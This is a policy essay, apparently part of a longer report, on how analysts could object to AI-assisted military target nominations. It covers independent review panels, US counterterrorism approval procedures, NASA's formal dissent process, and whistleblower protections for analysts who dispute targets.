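An analyst who opposes a war could try to slow it by objecting to everything. If analysts objected to 30 per cent of the sound nominations in the example, they would file about 306 objections, and only 4 per cent of those would be right. Few holds would then justify the delay they caused. Requiring specific evidence would make this tactic harder, and an analyst whose objections consistently failed could keep the right to log them but lose the power to trigger a hold. That restriction would need safeguards, or commanders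 could use it against analysts who were merely inconvenient.

The enemy could also exploit the rule. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes an earlier Pentagon concern that a legal presumption of civilian status would encourage fighters to hide among civilians, knowing that American forces had to hesitate. A force that painted a playground beside a launcher store might delay a strike by a day. Keeping the length of holds secret would help a little, and an image taken at another time of day might show that children don't use the playground.

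Officers may also start lifting holds out of habit. An officer who lifted all 41 holds in the example without reading them would be right 29 times, so most of the feedback would reinforce the habit. Time pressure makes this worse. Dorsey describes target lists so long that people skip verification. She also warns of anchoring, in which an early estimate keeps influencing people after new information contradicts it. An officer who has already approved the compound may read the new image as confirmation.

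Greipl thinks that time limits and other restrictions that make people engage with the software's output may help, but are unlikely to be enough. Requiring new evidence before anyone can lift a hold makes it harder to lift holds out of habit, because a click is no longer enough. It would also help if the person reading the new image did not know what the software or the first officer had concluded. Someone asked only what is lying in the yard is more likely to say that it looks like pipe.

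## Who outside the approving chain could decide a dispute?

Ideally, whoever reviews new imagery to settle a dispute should have no stake in the strike. If an analyst's objection goes back to the officer who wants the target approved, the analyst is only asking that officer to reconsider. Many officers would do so honestly, but the officer has already accepted the evidence once, has a target list to fill, and will look careless if a walled compound accepted as a target turns out to be a farm.

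No existing office is well suited to be the outside reviewer. The most workable choice is probably a small panel of people from outside the command, on duty day and night. It could keep a disputed target on hold or refer it to a more senior commander, but it could not order a strike. Nobody is known to have proposed this exact arrangement, though parts of it exist in American rules for counterterrorism strikes and in NASA's procedure for engineers who disagree with a project manager.

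### Five possible reviewers

A useful reviewer must be independent of the people who want the target and know enough to judge the evidence. The reviewer also needs permission to see that evidence, time to decide before the target is lost, and the power to act on the decision. Most entries in the table are judgements, since nobody has tested these reviewers side by side.

| Reviewer | Independence | Knowledge | Access to secret evidence | Speed | Power today |
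|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher headquarters | Outside the local staff, but wants the same campaign to succeed | Usually sees a summary | Full | Minutes to weeks | Can overrule the commander |
| Separate intelligence agency | Good, unless its own data is in dispute | Strong on what the target is, weaker on who is nearby | Nearly full | 48 hours to ten working days for vetting | Advises |
| Civilian-protection cell | Good at the Pentagon, poor inside a command | Strong on civilians, weaker on enemy forces | Varies | Hours, if it works beside the targeting staff | Advises |
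| Inspector general | Strong | Weak on live targeting | Can demand it | Months | Recommends changes afterwards |
| Standing duty panel | Depends on who appoints and pays its members | Mixed by design | Full, if the members have the right clearances | Minutes to hours | None, since no such panel is known to exist |

Military lawyers, and allies who can refuse a target, already act as some outside check, but it is not their job to settle an analyst's dispute over an image. An inspector general would be better suited to auditing a panel's decisions and receiving complaints of reprisal than to ruling on a target the same day.

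A reviewer's need for access to secrets is easy to underestimate. If the case for the compound rests partly on an intercepted phone call that only a few people are allowed to read, a reviewer outside that group would see the irrigation pipe but not the call. The command could then dismiss any doubt by saying that the reviewer had not seen all the evidence.

A higher headquarters has full access and full authority, but it can be slow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula recalls the early air war in Afghanistan, when the four-star head of US Central Command had to approve every bomb. He says restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. In 2015, planners told him a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. Deptula blames that delay on a demand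 for certainty that no civilian would be harmed, so the rank of the approver was only part of the problem. His examples also count more against sending every target upward than against sending only the disputed ones.

If an intelligence agency decides the dispute, it may be reviewing its own mistake, as the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been at Minab. A reviewer therefore needs to work for someone else and use different evidence. Palantir has shown a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses the radius and most of the data. If the reviewer runs the search with the command's settings and outdated records, it will probably produce the same wrong answer. According to ProPublica, visual investigations found that maps had marked the Minab building as a school since at least 2013, so a search of public maps might have been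 enough to catch the mistake.

A duty panel could combine the knowledge that the other reviewers have separately. It might have three members: an imagery analyst from an agency that did not supply the disputed data, a specialist in civilian harm, and an officer from another command who has targeting experience.

For the compound, the panel would receive the image of the pipes, the drone film of a launcher entering on 18 April, and a short statement from each side, but not the software's score. If a member asked about the second gate, the panel would learn that nobody had watched it. The panel would then keep the hold until a drone had filmed the yard, and would set a time for that flight. If the command could not spare a drone, it could ask the next commander up to approve the strike, with the panel's finding attached.

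### Strikes on named suspects since 2013

The Obama administration's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, adopted in May 2013 and released in redacted form in 2016, gave senior officials outside the nominating agency a formal say over individual targets. The guidance covered counterterrorism operations outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", so it did not apply to the main war zones.

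An agency that wanted to kill a named suspect had to write a profile that noted gaps in the intelligence and any inconclusive or contradictory reports. Its lawyers had to confirm that the person was a lawful target. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, wrote a separate assessment. Deputies from eight departments and agencies then considered whether they could confidently conclude that the person met the standard, given any credible information that cast doubt on that conclusion. Finally, each department submitted its head's position.

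If the heads were unanimous, the head of the nominating agency could approve the strike after notifying the President, but could not delegate that decision. If they disagreed and the nominating agency still wanted to go ahead, the President decided, with everyone's views in writing.

Under this rule, a dissenting department could not veto a strike, but its objection took the decision away from the agency that wanted to strike. A military command could adopt a similar rule, with its commander approving undisputed targets and the next level up deciding on targets with unresolved objections.

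The rule gives the nominating agency a reason to resolve doubts early, but also a reason to pressure the doubters. Pomper (2022), in *Targeted Killing and the Rule of Law*, gives some reason to worry about that pressure. He had worked on civilian-casualty policy at the National Security Council, and he told a Senate committee that meetings of government lawyers about a proposed operation are generally aimed at getting to "yes". Dissenters may defend a point of principle while giving way in practice. Pomper was describing lawyers, but intelligence officials in such meetings would probably feel the same pressure. There appears to be no public count of how many nominations went to the President because officials disagreed.

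The guidance also gave individual analysts no standing, so their doubts could reach the deputies only through a profile or an assessment. It dealt mainly with people, and a compound full of launchers would have been closer to the targets covered in a separate section, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores. Agencies could nominate those targets through their own procedures once the President had approved an overall plan.

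Two of its other provisions are worth copying. Any participating department could at any time propose removing a person from the list, and the counterterrorism centre then had to update the profile. When a fleeting opportunity required departing from the approved plan, the President decided, and White House staff consulted other departments as time allowed. In ordinary dynamic targeting, by contrast, a short deadline usually means that someone more junior decides.

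The procedure could work only for a small number of cases. If the deputies spent ten minutes on each name, 1,000 names would take about 167 hours, or almost a week of nonstop meetings.

Later administrations disagreed about how much to review. In 2017, President Trump's first administration replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. Agencies now proposed "operating principles" that could cover a long campaign as well as a single target. These included the expected pace of strikes and how far down agencies would delegate approval. Disagreements between departments still went to more senior officials, but as far as the redacted text shows, they were mostly about the rules for a campaign and no longer about each name.

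President Biden's administration restored review by name in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the President approved each named person after other agencies reviewed the case, whether or not those agencies disagreed. Kokotakis (2023) notes that the memorandum covered every country except Iraq and Syria.

President Trump rescinded it on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. The next month, Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that eased both the limits on airstrikes and executive oversight of them, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

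Monitors cited by ProPublica recorded 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. The looser rules probably contributed, though the administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign. A committee of senior officials could probably review 125 strikes a year, or about one every three days. It could not review the thousand or more targets struck on the first day in Iran, and none of these rules was meant for a war of that kind.

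### How NASA takes a dispute past the project manager

NASA's procedure starts with the individual specialist, whom the counterterrorism rules left out. It grew out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had wanted images of the shuttle's wing while it was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues studied the accident and argued that NASA's culture and team dynamics made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news.

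The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) quotes the board's condition that NASA headquarters should fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA first tried a system modelled on the Navy's submarine-safety programme, in which specialists held agency-wide warrants. It later moved to parallel chains for project management, engineering, safety and health. The people in the technical chains are called technical authorities.

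A formal dissent under NASA's current rules goes through these steps:

1. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent.
2. When time permits, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions, the likely consequences and their recommendations.
3. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also receives notice.
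4. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

In urgent cases the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. With a fleeting target, a panel might have time for a three-minute call but not for a form. Agreeing on the facts first would also help, because the analyst and the officer might both accept that the tubes are pipes and disagree only about the gate.

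Hyde and colleagues also write that, before anyone files, the technical authority is supposed to look for people who may disagree, help them settle the matter within the project, and explain their reasoning to the manager. A junior analyst who disagrees with a colonel could use this kind of help.

The funding rule is meant to stop a project from buying the technical authorities' agreement. The directorates that run missions may fund the authorities, but only if the money reaches the local space centre in a way that nobody can use to influence their judgement or threaten their jobs. This is weaker than the direct headquarters funding the board wanted. The centre's management, not the project's, signs the authorities' performance appraisals. However, the project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's own engineering authority, which is a strange power to give the person under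 scrutiny.

The manager can also "proceed at risk" while a dispute is open, after which the next level up must be informed. That may be sensible during a long engineering project, when a team can often change a design later, but it would be a bad general rule for strikes.

Another NASA rule requires that when a decision puts people in danger, they or their representatives must formally consent. Targeting lacks this safeguard because a family in a targeted compound cannot be asked. That is a good reason to reserve a seat on the panel for someone whose job is to consider the danger to them.

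The evidence that NASA's procedure works is thin. An early presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, refers to numerous dissents that led to improvements, but there appears to be no public tally. In 2017 the agency began to review whether its technical authorities met the accident board's intent. The resulting memo, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), records that senior managers kept the independent funding and ordered better communication about how to escalate a dissent. Apparently some staff still did not know the process well enough fifteen years after the accident. The memo does not report the outcomes of individual cases.

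NASA had had an independent route for dissent for almost two decades when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, but it did not stop a programme goal from outweighing technical doubts. Several of the capsule's thrusters failed on the way. In February 2026, a NASA-appointed team reported that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. NASA's safety advisory panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges the same month. Roberto thinks many of the *Columbia* problems had returned.

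The procedure might appeal to commanders because a ruling from outside the project can end a long-running dispute, even if the dissenter loses. Hyde and colleagues call such disputes "churn," and they most often drag on because someone still strongly disagrees but has never filed a dissent that would force a decision.

### A possible home in the Pentagon

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm would be the most natural host for a duty panel if enough of it still existed. In August 2021, an American missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, adopted an action plan on civilian harm in 2022. In 2023, the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and issued an instruction that made the work standing policy.

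ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 200 people had been assigned to the programme, roughly 30 of them at the Center and others in regional commands and special-operations headquarters. Before an attack, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, analyse the risks, and check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they were supposed to look into reports of harm and put the lessons into training.

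There is some evidence that commanders found the work useful. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Center, described Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, as very supportive. Bradley ordered reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and required changes based on the findings. During his confirmation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine wrote that commanders saw positive effects. Former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. That is plausible, but they were judging their own work, and no published comparison shows how many deaths it prevented.

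The programme gave advice and had no power to hold a target. Its staff inside the commands also worked for the commanders they advised. A panel would therefore work better at the Center, with a secure link to each command. Advisers inside a command could explain local conditions to the panel but should not vote on their own commander's targets.

The programme shrank quickly after Hegseth made "lethality" the priority in 2025. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of it had gone and that most commands had no more than one adviser. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the Pentagon refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon cannot formally close the Center without Congress, but Bryant said that the Center had "no mission or mandate or budget". The Minab inquiry reportedly faulted the cuts, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon had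 restored any more of the programme by late 2026.

Rebuilding enough of it for a panel would take few people. Keeping three seats filled all 168 hours of the week requires 13 people working 40 hours each, or nine working 60. Central Command's old team of ten was about that size, although it had other work. Since the law still requires the Center to exist, Congress could assign it the panel, fund the members separately, and require the Center to sign their performance appraisals, an arrangement NASA uses for its technical authorities.

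### Would an outside reviewer weaken command?

Soldiers expect one commander to have both the authority to act and the responsibility for the result, and an outside reviewer separates the two. If the panel puts the strike on the compound on hold and a launcher leaves through the second gate and kills ten soldiers, the commander has to answer for deaths that the panel's decision made possible. The panel also sees only one target, without the commander's view of the whole operation. The strike may have to happen at 16:00 because aircraft will be passing through a gap in the enemy's air defences then.

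A panel could also make it less clear who is responsible for checking a target. A commander who knows that a panel examines disputes may check targets less carefully, while the panel may assume that the commander has evidence it has not seen. Military planners made a similar assumption about the CIA before the Belgrade embassy bombing. Critics of the civilian-harm programme also worried that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly.

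The usual reply is that a reviewer who can only hold a target or refer it upward does not take command. A commander must still approve every strike and is the only one who signs for it. The military already sends some decisions above the commander, such as strikes expected to cause high civilian harm. The 2013 guidance moved a decision upward when officials disagreed, and stated that the coordination was "not intended to interfere with the traditional command and control authority" of the agencies. NASA's rules similarly leave the project manager ultimately responsible, even though technical authorities must concur when safety risks remain.

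This reply is convincing in the case of the compound. The hold delays the strike, but the commander can appeal to a more senior commander, who can weigh the gap in the air defences against the missing view of the gate. If the senior commander approves the strike and the compound turns out to be a farm, the record shows who decided and what they knew.

The reply mostly fails for a truck that will disappear in ten minutes, because holding the strike for 15 minutes has the same effect as forbidding it. The panel would in practice be making the commander's decision without being responsible for the troops. A version of NASA's "proceed at risk" rule makes more sense here. The panel would give a second opinion on the analyst's objection within the time available, the commander could still go ahead, and the next commander up would learn of the disagreement immediately. The full hold could still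 apply to a truck in a crowded market.

The danger that a commander will rely too heavily on the panel is harder to remove. The panel could state only that an objection does not justify a longer hold, and avoid words like "cleared", but busy people would probably still treat that as clearance. Auditors could watch for such reliance by comparing how often the panel and the commander made the same mistake.

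A panel would also need protection from the people it inconveniences. Hegseth had described the military's uniformed lawyers as "roadblocks", and he fired the most senior of them a month after taking office. Fixed terms for panel members, with notice to Congress of any early removal, would make similar firings harder. The 2013 guidance required updates to Congress at least every three months on the people approved for lethal action, and a panel could report its holds and referrals on the same schedule.

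Referral has a more basic limit, because every American chain of command ends with the defence secretary and the President. A dispute about Minab could have reached the same Pentagon leaders who were reportedly demanding targets. They might still have approved the strike, but they would have had to approve it for that one building, with an analyst's statement attached saying it was now a school.

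## What would protect an analyst who objects?

An analyst who writes that a building on the target list is now a school may delay a strike that the analyst's boss wants. The boss could respond with a poor evaluation, a transfer or a recommendation to withdraw the analyst's security clearance. US law forbids many such reprisals, but Congress wrote it mainly for people who report wrongdoing, and an analyst who doubts a target may have no wrongdoing to report. An analyst who is a soldier therefore has clearer protection for sending the doubt to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste, than for telling the officer who could stop the strike.

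Congress could protect any logged objection made in good faith, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. But investigations would still be slow, and some penalties are too small or indirect for any law to cover.

### What the law covers now

For uniformed analysts, section 1034 of title 10 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from punishing a member of the armed forces for a lawful communication to a member of Congress or an inspector general, whatever the subject. Communications to the chain of command are protected only if the member reasonably believes they show a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, serious waste of money, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety. Threats by soldiers or officials to kill or injure people also count. The member's motive is irrelevant, and the protection applies even if reporting problems is part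 of the job, as it is for an analyst.

The ban covers threats, withheld promotions, demeaning changes of duty and investigations opened as punishment. A superior who knows that subordinates are harassing the member and does nothing also breaks the rule. A separate provision, 10 U.S.C. §932, makes intentional retaliation a military crime.

A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects civilian staff of the main intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency. It covers reports of even plain "mismanagement" made to a supervisor, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees. The section leaves enforcement to the President. Presidential Policy Directive 19, signed by President Obama in 2012, also bars officials from punishing a whistleblower through decisions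 about their security clearance, and lets an employee who loses an internal review ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case.

The civilian law does not apply if the agency dismisses the employee under certain national-security powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

Contractors who work for those agencies have nearly the same protection, and in 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for what they can report from gross mismanagement to mismanagement. Their employer cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that a government official asked for it, unless the official gave an order that left the employer no choice. Other defence contractors come under a separate law that mostly concerns misconduct on contracts.

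| Analyst | What counts when told to a supervisor | Who investigates | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformed | Violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, specific danger to the public | Usually the service's inspector general, with the Pentagon's approving the result | Corrected record; possible discipline; appeal to the defence secretary |
| Intelligence civilian | The same, except that ordinary mismanagement is enough | The Pentagon's inspector general, for defence intelligence staff | Reinstatement, back pay or other correction, if the agency head agrees |
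| Intelligence contractor | Same as for intelligence civilians | The inspector general responsible for the agency or contract | Similar corrections, though the contractor is the employer |

*Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, describes how inspectors general divide their work. Most other Pentagon civilians have to go to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency.

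### Is "this target is poorly supported" a protected statement?

Suppose a sergeant tells the head of target development that the case for striking the walled compound rests on one blurry video, but does not say that anyone has broken a rule. Section 1034 probably does not protect that statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) quotes a definition of whistleblowing as lawfully reporting "waste, fraud, abuse and corruption", and a weak inference from a video is none of these.

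The sergeant could try to present the doubt as something on the list. If the folder lacks the notes on collateral damage that the Joint Chiefs' standards require, the sergeant can point to a broken rule, although lawyers might dispute whether those standards count as a regulation. If the officer refuses a feasible check, the sergeant can argue that the refusal violates the duty under the law of war to verify targets.

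An analyst's objection fits more naturally under danger to the public. A missile aimed at a school is surely a substantial and specific danger, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that courts have not required a catastrophe. But section 1034 does not say whether the "public" includes families in a country that the United States is bombing, and no court is known to have ruled on an objection to a target. A one in three chance that someone lives in the compound would be even harder to classify as a substantial and specific danger to the public.

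If the sergeant sends the same sentence to an inspector general, the law forbids reprisal whether or not the sentence describes wrongdoing. However, an inspector general cannot stop a strike that afternoon, so the strongest protection applies to the channel where the warning is least useful. Even then, section 1034 requires an investigation of reprisal only when the original message fits a category on the list. A civilian at the Defense Intelligence Agency is better off, because approving a building as a target based on a ten-year-old record could plausibly be called mismanagement.

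British law is clearer about foreign victims. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers disclosures about danger to the health or safety of "any individual", in Britain or abroad. But it excludes members of the armed forces and intelligence agency staff, so many of the analysts most likely to see a bad nomination cannot use it.

The AI whistleblower bills do not fill the gap either. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe both as covering people who work in the AI industry. A Palantir engineer who warned that Maven fails to flag old intelligence might qualify, but an Army sergeant who uses Maven would not. The amendment adds contractors, but probably not companies that only supply analysts to a command. Senator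 Schiff's HALO Act would cover military users who report concerns about AI, but it might still not protect an analyst who objects to targeting a particular compound and has no complaint about the software.

The direct solution is to expand both lists to include a good-faith objection to a target nomination, made to anyone in the approving chain or to an outside reviewer. The Pentagon might be able to provide some of this protection without Congress. Section 1034 treats any officer detailed to serve as an inspector general "at any level" as an inspector general. If the officer who receives objections were also detailed as an inspector general, a uniformed analyst's lawful objection would have the broader protection. This would be a slightly awkward use of the title, and it would not help civilians much.

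### What happens to people who complain

Few complaints of reprisal or restriction lead to an investigation by the Pentagon inspector general's own staff. Restriction means stopping a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general. In the 2021 financial year the office received 1,680 such complaints and closed 1,676, according to *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data* (Popovich, 2022). Its reprisal staff closed 23 investigations, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the closed complaints. The share investigated by any body is higher, because the armed services investigate many cases themselves, and the office reviewed 857 cases that year as an overseer.

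The more recent numbers are similar in scale. From October 2023 to March 2024, the DoD inspector general's office completed seven investigations of reprisal, restriction and senior officials' misconduct, and oversaw another 169 (DoD OIG, 2024). From April to September 2025, it closed nine reprisal investigations and substantiated one (DoD OIG, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026). That case involved Honeywell, a contractor, so the office substantiated no reprisal against a soldier or civil servant in its own investigations during those six months. It also substantiated two of four restriction cases. In the next half-year, it concluded 15 investigations across all three categories (DoW OIG, *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, 2026).

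Older figures are similar. *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger*, given to Congress, reports that the office had dismissed 86 per cent of its military cases without a full investigation since promising reforms in 2011. It had substantiated 7 of more than 1,300 complaints from civilians and contractors.

A low success rate may not be the investigators' fault, since many complaints may be weak and some may be about ordinary disputes with a boss. But an analyst deciding whether to object would be right to expect little help.

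Reprisal investigations are also slow. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2015) found that military reprisal investigations closed in the 2013 and 2014 financial years took an average of 526 days, against an internal limit of 180. Whistleblower Network News, summarising a later official report, gives an average of 541 days for military and contractor cases in 2018, up from 394 the year before. At that pace, an analyst who lost a posting on the first day of the Iran war would hear the result in late August 2027. These averages are several years old, and current ones may differ. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that inspectors general across the government are now losing staff and conducting less oversight.

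An analyst can win a complaint without anyone facing consequences. The Pentagon's inspector general found that someone in a military intelligence battalion of the Georgia Army National Guard had illegally restricted a soldier's communications. In September 2025 the Army reported that a commanding general had closed the matter without taking action against that person.

Losing a clearance may be worse for analysts than a bad evaluation, because they cannot do their job without a clearance. In 2024 the DoD OIG substantiated a complaint that an official at a Navy cyberwarfare unit had recommended revoking someone's access to classified information in reprisal (*Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, 2024). Wes Bryant, the former adviser on civilian harm, told ProPublica that the Pentagon put him on leave and jeopardised his clearance after he criticised cuts to the programme in two newspapers.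 Logging an objection is different from speaking to newspapers, but colleagues who watched may have concluded that either could put their clearances at risk.

### The dismissals

Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, lost his job in 2025 after his agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" the sites, but the agency concluded that they had not. According to Cohen, the agency did the full assessment without an express request from Central Command, because it assumed the work was its normal role. Defense Secretary Hegseth and the White House became angry with the agency's leaders once the press used the findings to contradict the President.

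The Pentagon gave no detailed public reason for removing Kruse. The leak may have angered officials as much as the analysis did, and a president may also want different people in senior posts. But one of Cohen's sources linked the episode to Minab, saying that the Pentagon and Central Command held back the usual third-stage review of the school strike because they did not want a repeat of what happened with Kruse. The official explanation was instead that the separate investigation had replaced the review. If the source is right, removing Kruse over an unwelcome assessment discouraged leaders from asking for another.

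Kruse's case shows the same gap in the law at a much higher rank. Section 1034 covers generals, but an unwelcome assessment that bombs did less damage than the President said does not report a crime or gross mismanagement.

The people who investigate reprisals have lost some job security. Reuters reported that President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general in 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The White House cited changing priorities. The Pentagon's office had an acting head for much of the year. In its report for April to September 2025, the office said the department had not tried to interfere with the office's independence.

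On the last day of that period, Hegseth signed a memo on complaints. He told senior officers that the inspector general process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". The memo requires inspectors general to assess each complaint's credibility within seven days, dismiss those that aren't credible, and track people who file repeated or frivolous ones, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm*. They must also identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous, according to Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*.

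Some of the memo's provisions might help analysts. The memo requires updates every 14 days to the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight told Nextgov that regular updates and an early credibility check could be beneficial (*Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence*, 2025), but she was more worried by the memo's assumption that complaints are false or malicious. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* objects that the memo does not specify who makes the seven-day assessment.

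Seven days is very little time to judge a complaint that depends on classified imagery. Tracking repeat complainants also suits targeting poorly, because an analyst may object often when the software repeats the same error. The memo covers complaints to inspectors general, so it would not automatically apply to logged objections. But an analyst who suffered reprisal for an objection would have to complain under its rules.

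### Stronger protection

Proving a boss's motive is usually the hardest part of a reprisal case. Under a presumption of reprisal, if an analyst received a worse evaluation, a transfer or a clearance review within, say, a year of objecting, the boss would have to prove that it would have happened anyway.

Suppose 50 analysts object in a year, and 9 of them receive poor evaluations when only 5 would have otherwise. About 4 of the 9 have probably suffered reprisal, but nobody can tell which, and each of the 9 is still slightly more likely than not to have earned the rating. If each analyst has to prove reprisal with only those figures, all 9 lose. A presumption of reprisal would let them all win unless the boss has other evidence. The boss should have that evidence for the 5 who did poor work, such as folders that reviewers sent back before the objection.

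Someone outside the unit should also write or countersign the analyst's evaluation, as at NASA, where project managers do not sign the appraisals of technical authorities. An outsider knows less about the analyst's daily work, so they would need to read a sample of the analyst's folders. The rule should apply to every analyst in the targeting cell. If it applied only to those who had objected, the outsider's signature would identify them as objectors for the rest of their careers.

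Anonymity would probably not protect an objector in a small cell. If six analysts work there and only one has studied the compound's second gate, an unsigned note about the gate identifies its writer. The software also records who opened the folder. And an outside panel could not ask an anonymous writer what the image of 19 April shows. It would be more practical to give the reviewer the objector's name but withhold it from the boss, or to send some folders to analysts at another base whom the boss does not supervise, though neither would hide the objector completely.

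American aviation has a useful model for getting people to report errors they would rather not admit. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

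Protection would matter most to the analyst who built the target folder. Suppose that analyst approved an algorithm's detection of a launcher in March and realised in April that the tubes were irrigation pipe. Objecting would mean admitting a mistake, so the analyst best placed to correct it would also have the most reason to stay silent. Immunity for honest errors that an analyst reports before a strike would make the admission much easier.

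NASA's aviation reporting system would not work for objections to a live target, because NASA studies reports after the event and an officer needs to hear the objection before the strike. A military could use named objections for live targets and reports without names for near misses and past errors. Immunity should cover analysts who object in good faith and turn out to be wrong, since most objections may fail even when the channel is working well, but it should not cover analysts who knowingly submit false evidence.

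### Penalties that nobody orders

A boss can punish an analyst without doing anything that looks like a personnel action. The analyst might get the worst shifts, be left out of the meeting where interesting work is assigned, or receive a lukewarm evaluation when colleagues get glowing ones. Some of this is illegal, because section 1034 covers withheld benefits and the civilian law covers significant changes in working conditions. But few investigators would spend 541 days on a lukewarm evaluation. Surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest that fear of such treatment can keep people quiet even if it rarely happens.

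A performance measure can penalise objectors even when no one intends it to. For example, a command might rate analysts by the number of nominations they process. An analyst who works for 480 minutes and spends 16 on each nomination gets through 30 in a shift. Writing two objections that take 40 minutes each reduces the total to 25, so the analyst looks 17 per cent less productive than a colleague who wrote none. Reprisal law would not help, because nobody has retaliated. There appears to be no public account of how the Pentagon rates its targeting analysts, but the pressure to supply targets before the Iran war would have made such a measure tempting.

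At minimum, a command should count a well-supported objection as completed work. It could also score the confidence levels that analysts enter, using a method from weather forecasting called the Brier score. Write the analyst's stated chance that a nomination is wrong as *f*, and let *o* be 1 if it proves wrong and 0 if it proves sound. The penalty is:

(*f* − *o*)²

Suppose three of ten doubtful nominations prove wrong. An analyst who put the chance of error at 30 per cent each time has an average penalty of 0.21. The penalty is 0.57 for an analyst who put it at 90 per cent each time, and 0.30 for one who saw no problem with any of them and so put it at zero. The analyst who expressed modest doubt does better than both the one who overstated the risk and the one who kept quiet, even though seven of the ten doubts were mistaken.

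Scoring analysts' objections works only if someone later finds out which nominations were wrong, and that may never happen for buildings that nobody struck. A score based on a handful of cases would also mostly reflect luck. Using the scores for training and for comparing groups would be safer than using them to decide one analyst's promotion.

### Would protection shelter poor work?

Some current and former officials agree with Hegseth that people use complaints to settle scores. A complaint can delay a promotion or retirement, Reuters reported, so the accusation itself can be a punishment. One official who supported the memo expected it to reduce frivolous complaints and leave more time for important ones, according to StratNews Global.

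The same could happen with protected objections. An analyst who expects a bad evaluation in June could log a dozen objections in May and then blame the evaluation on them. A commander who feared an investigation might keep an analyst who routinely misreads imagery, which would also endanger civilians.

The protection should stop a boss from penalising an analyst for objecting, but leave the boss free to act on other problems. The presumption could apply only to objections the analyst made before receiving notice of the bad evaluation, and earlier written warnings could rebut it.

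Testing the analyst's motives would be a mistake. Section 1034 already treats motive as irrelevant, and the same rule suits targeting, because an image of irrigation pipe is just as informative if the analyst who submits it dislikes the colonel.

Faster decisions would help both sides. An 18-month investigation penalizes an innocent officer whose promotion is on hold and an analyst who spends those months in a pointless job. Hegseth's memo is aimed at a real problem, even if seven days is the wrong limit. An outside official could issue a provisional ruling within 30 days, after reading the objection log, the old and new evaluations and a sample of the analyst's folders. In the meantime, the officer's promotion would go ahead, and the analyst would keep the clearance and the post unless there was separate evidence of a security risk.

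## How many objections could a channel handle at wartime tempo?

In the invented example of 1,000 nominations a day, analysts object to about 41, which two reviewers on duty around the clock could probably settle. Analysts' time is the tighter limit. Twenty analysts sharing 1,000 nominations would have less than 15 minutes for each, and people who have no time to look closely find little to object to. At the pace of the Iran war's first day, a channel would be more likely to go unused than to be overloaded.

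### What the strike counts measure

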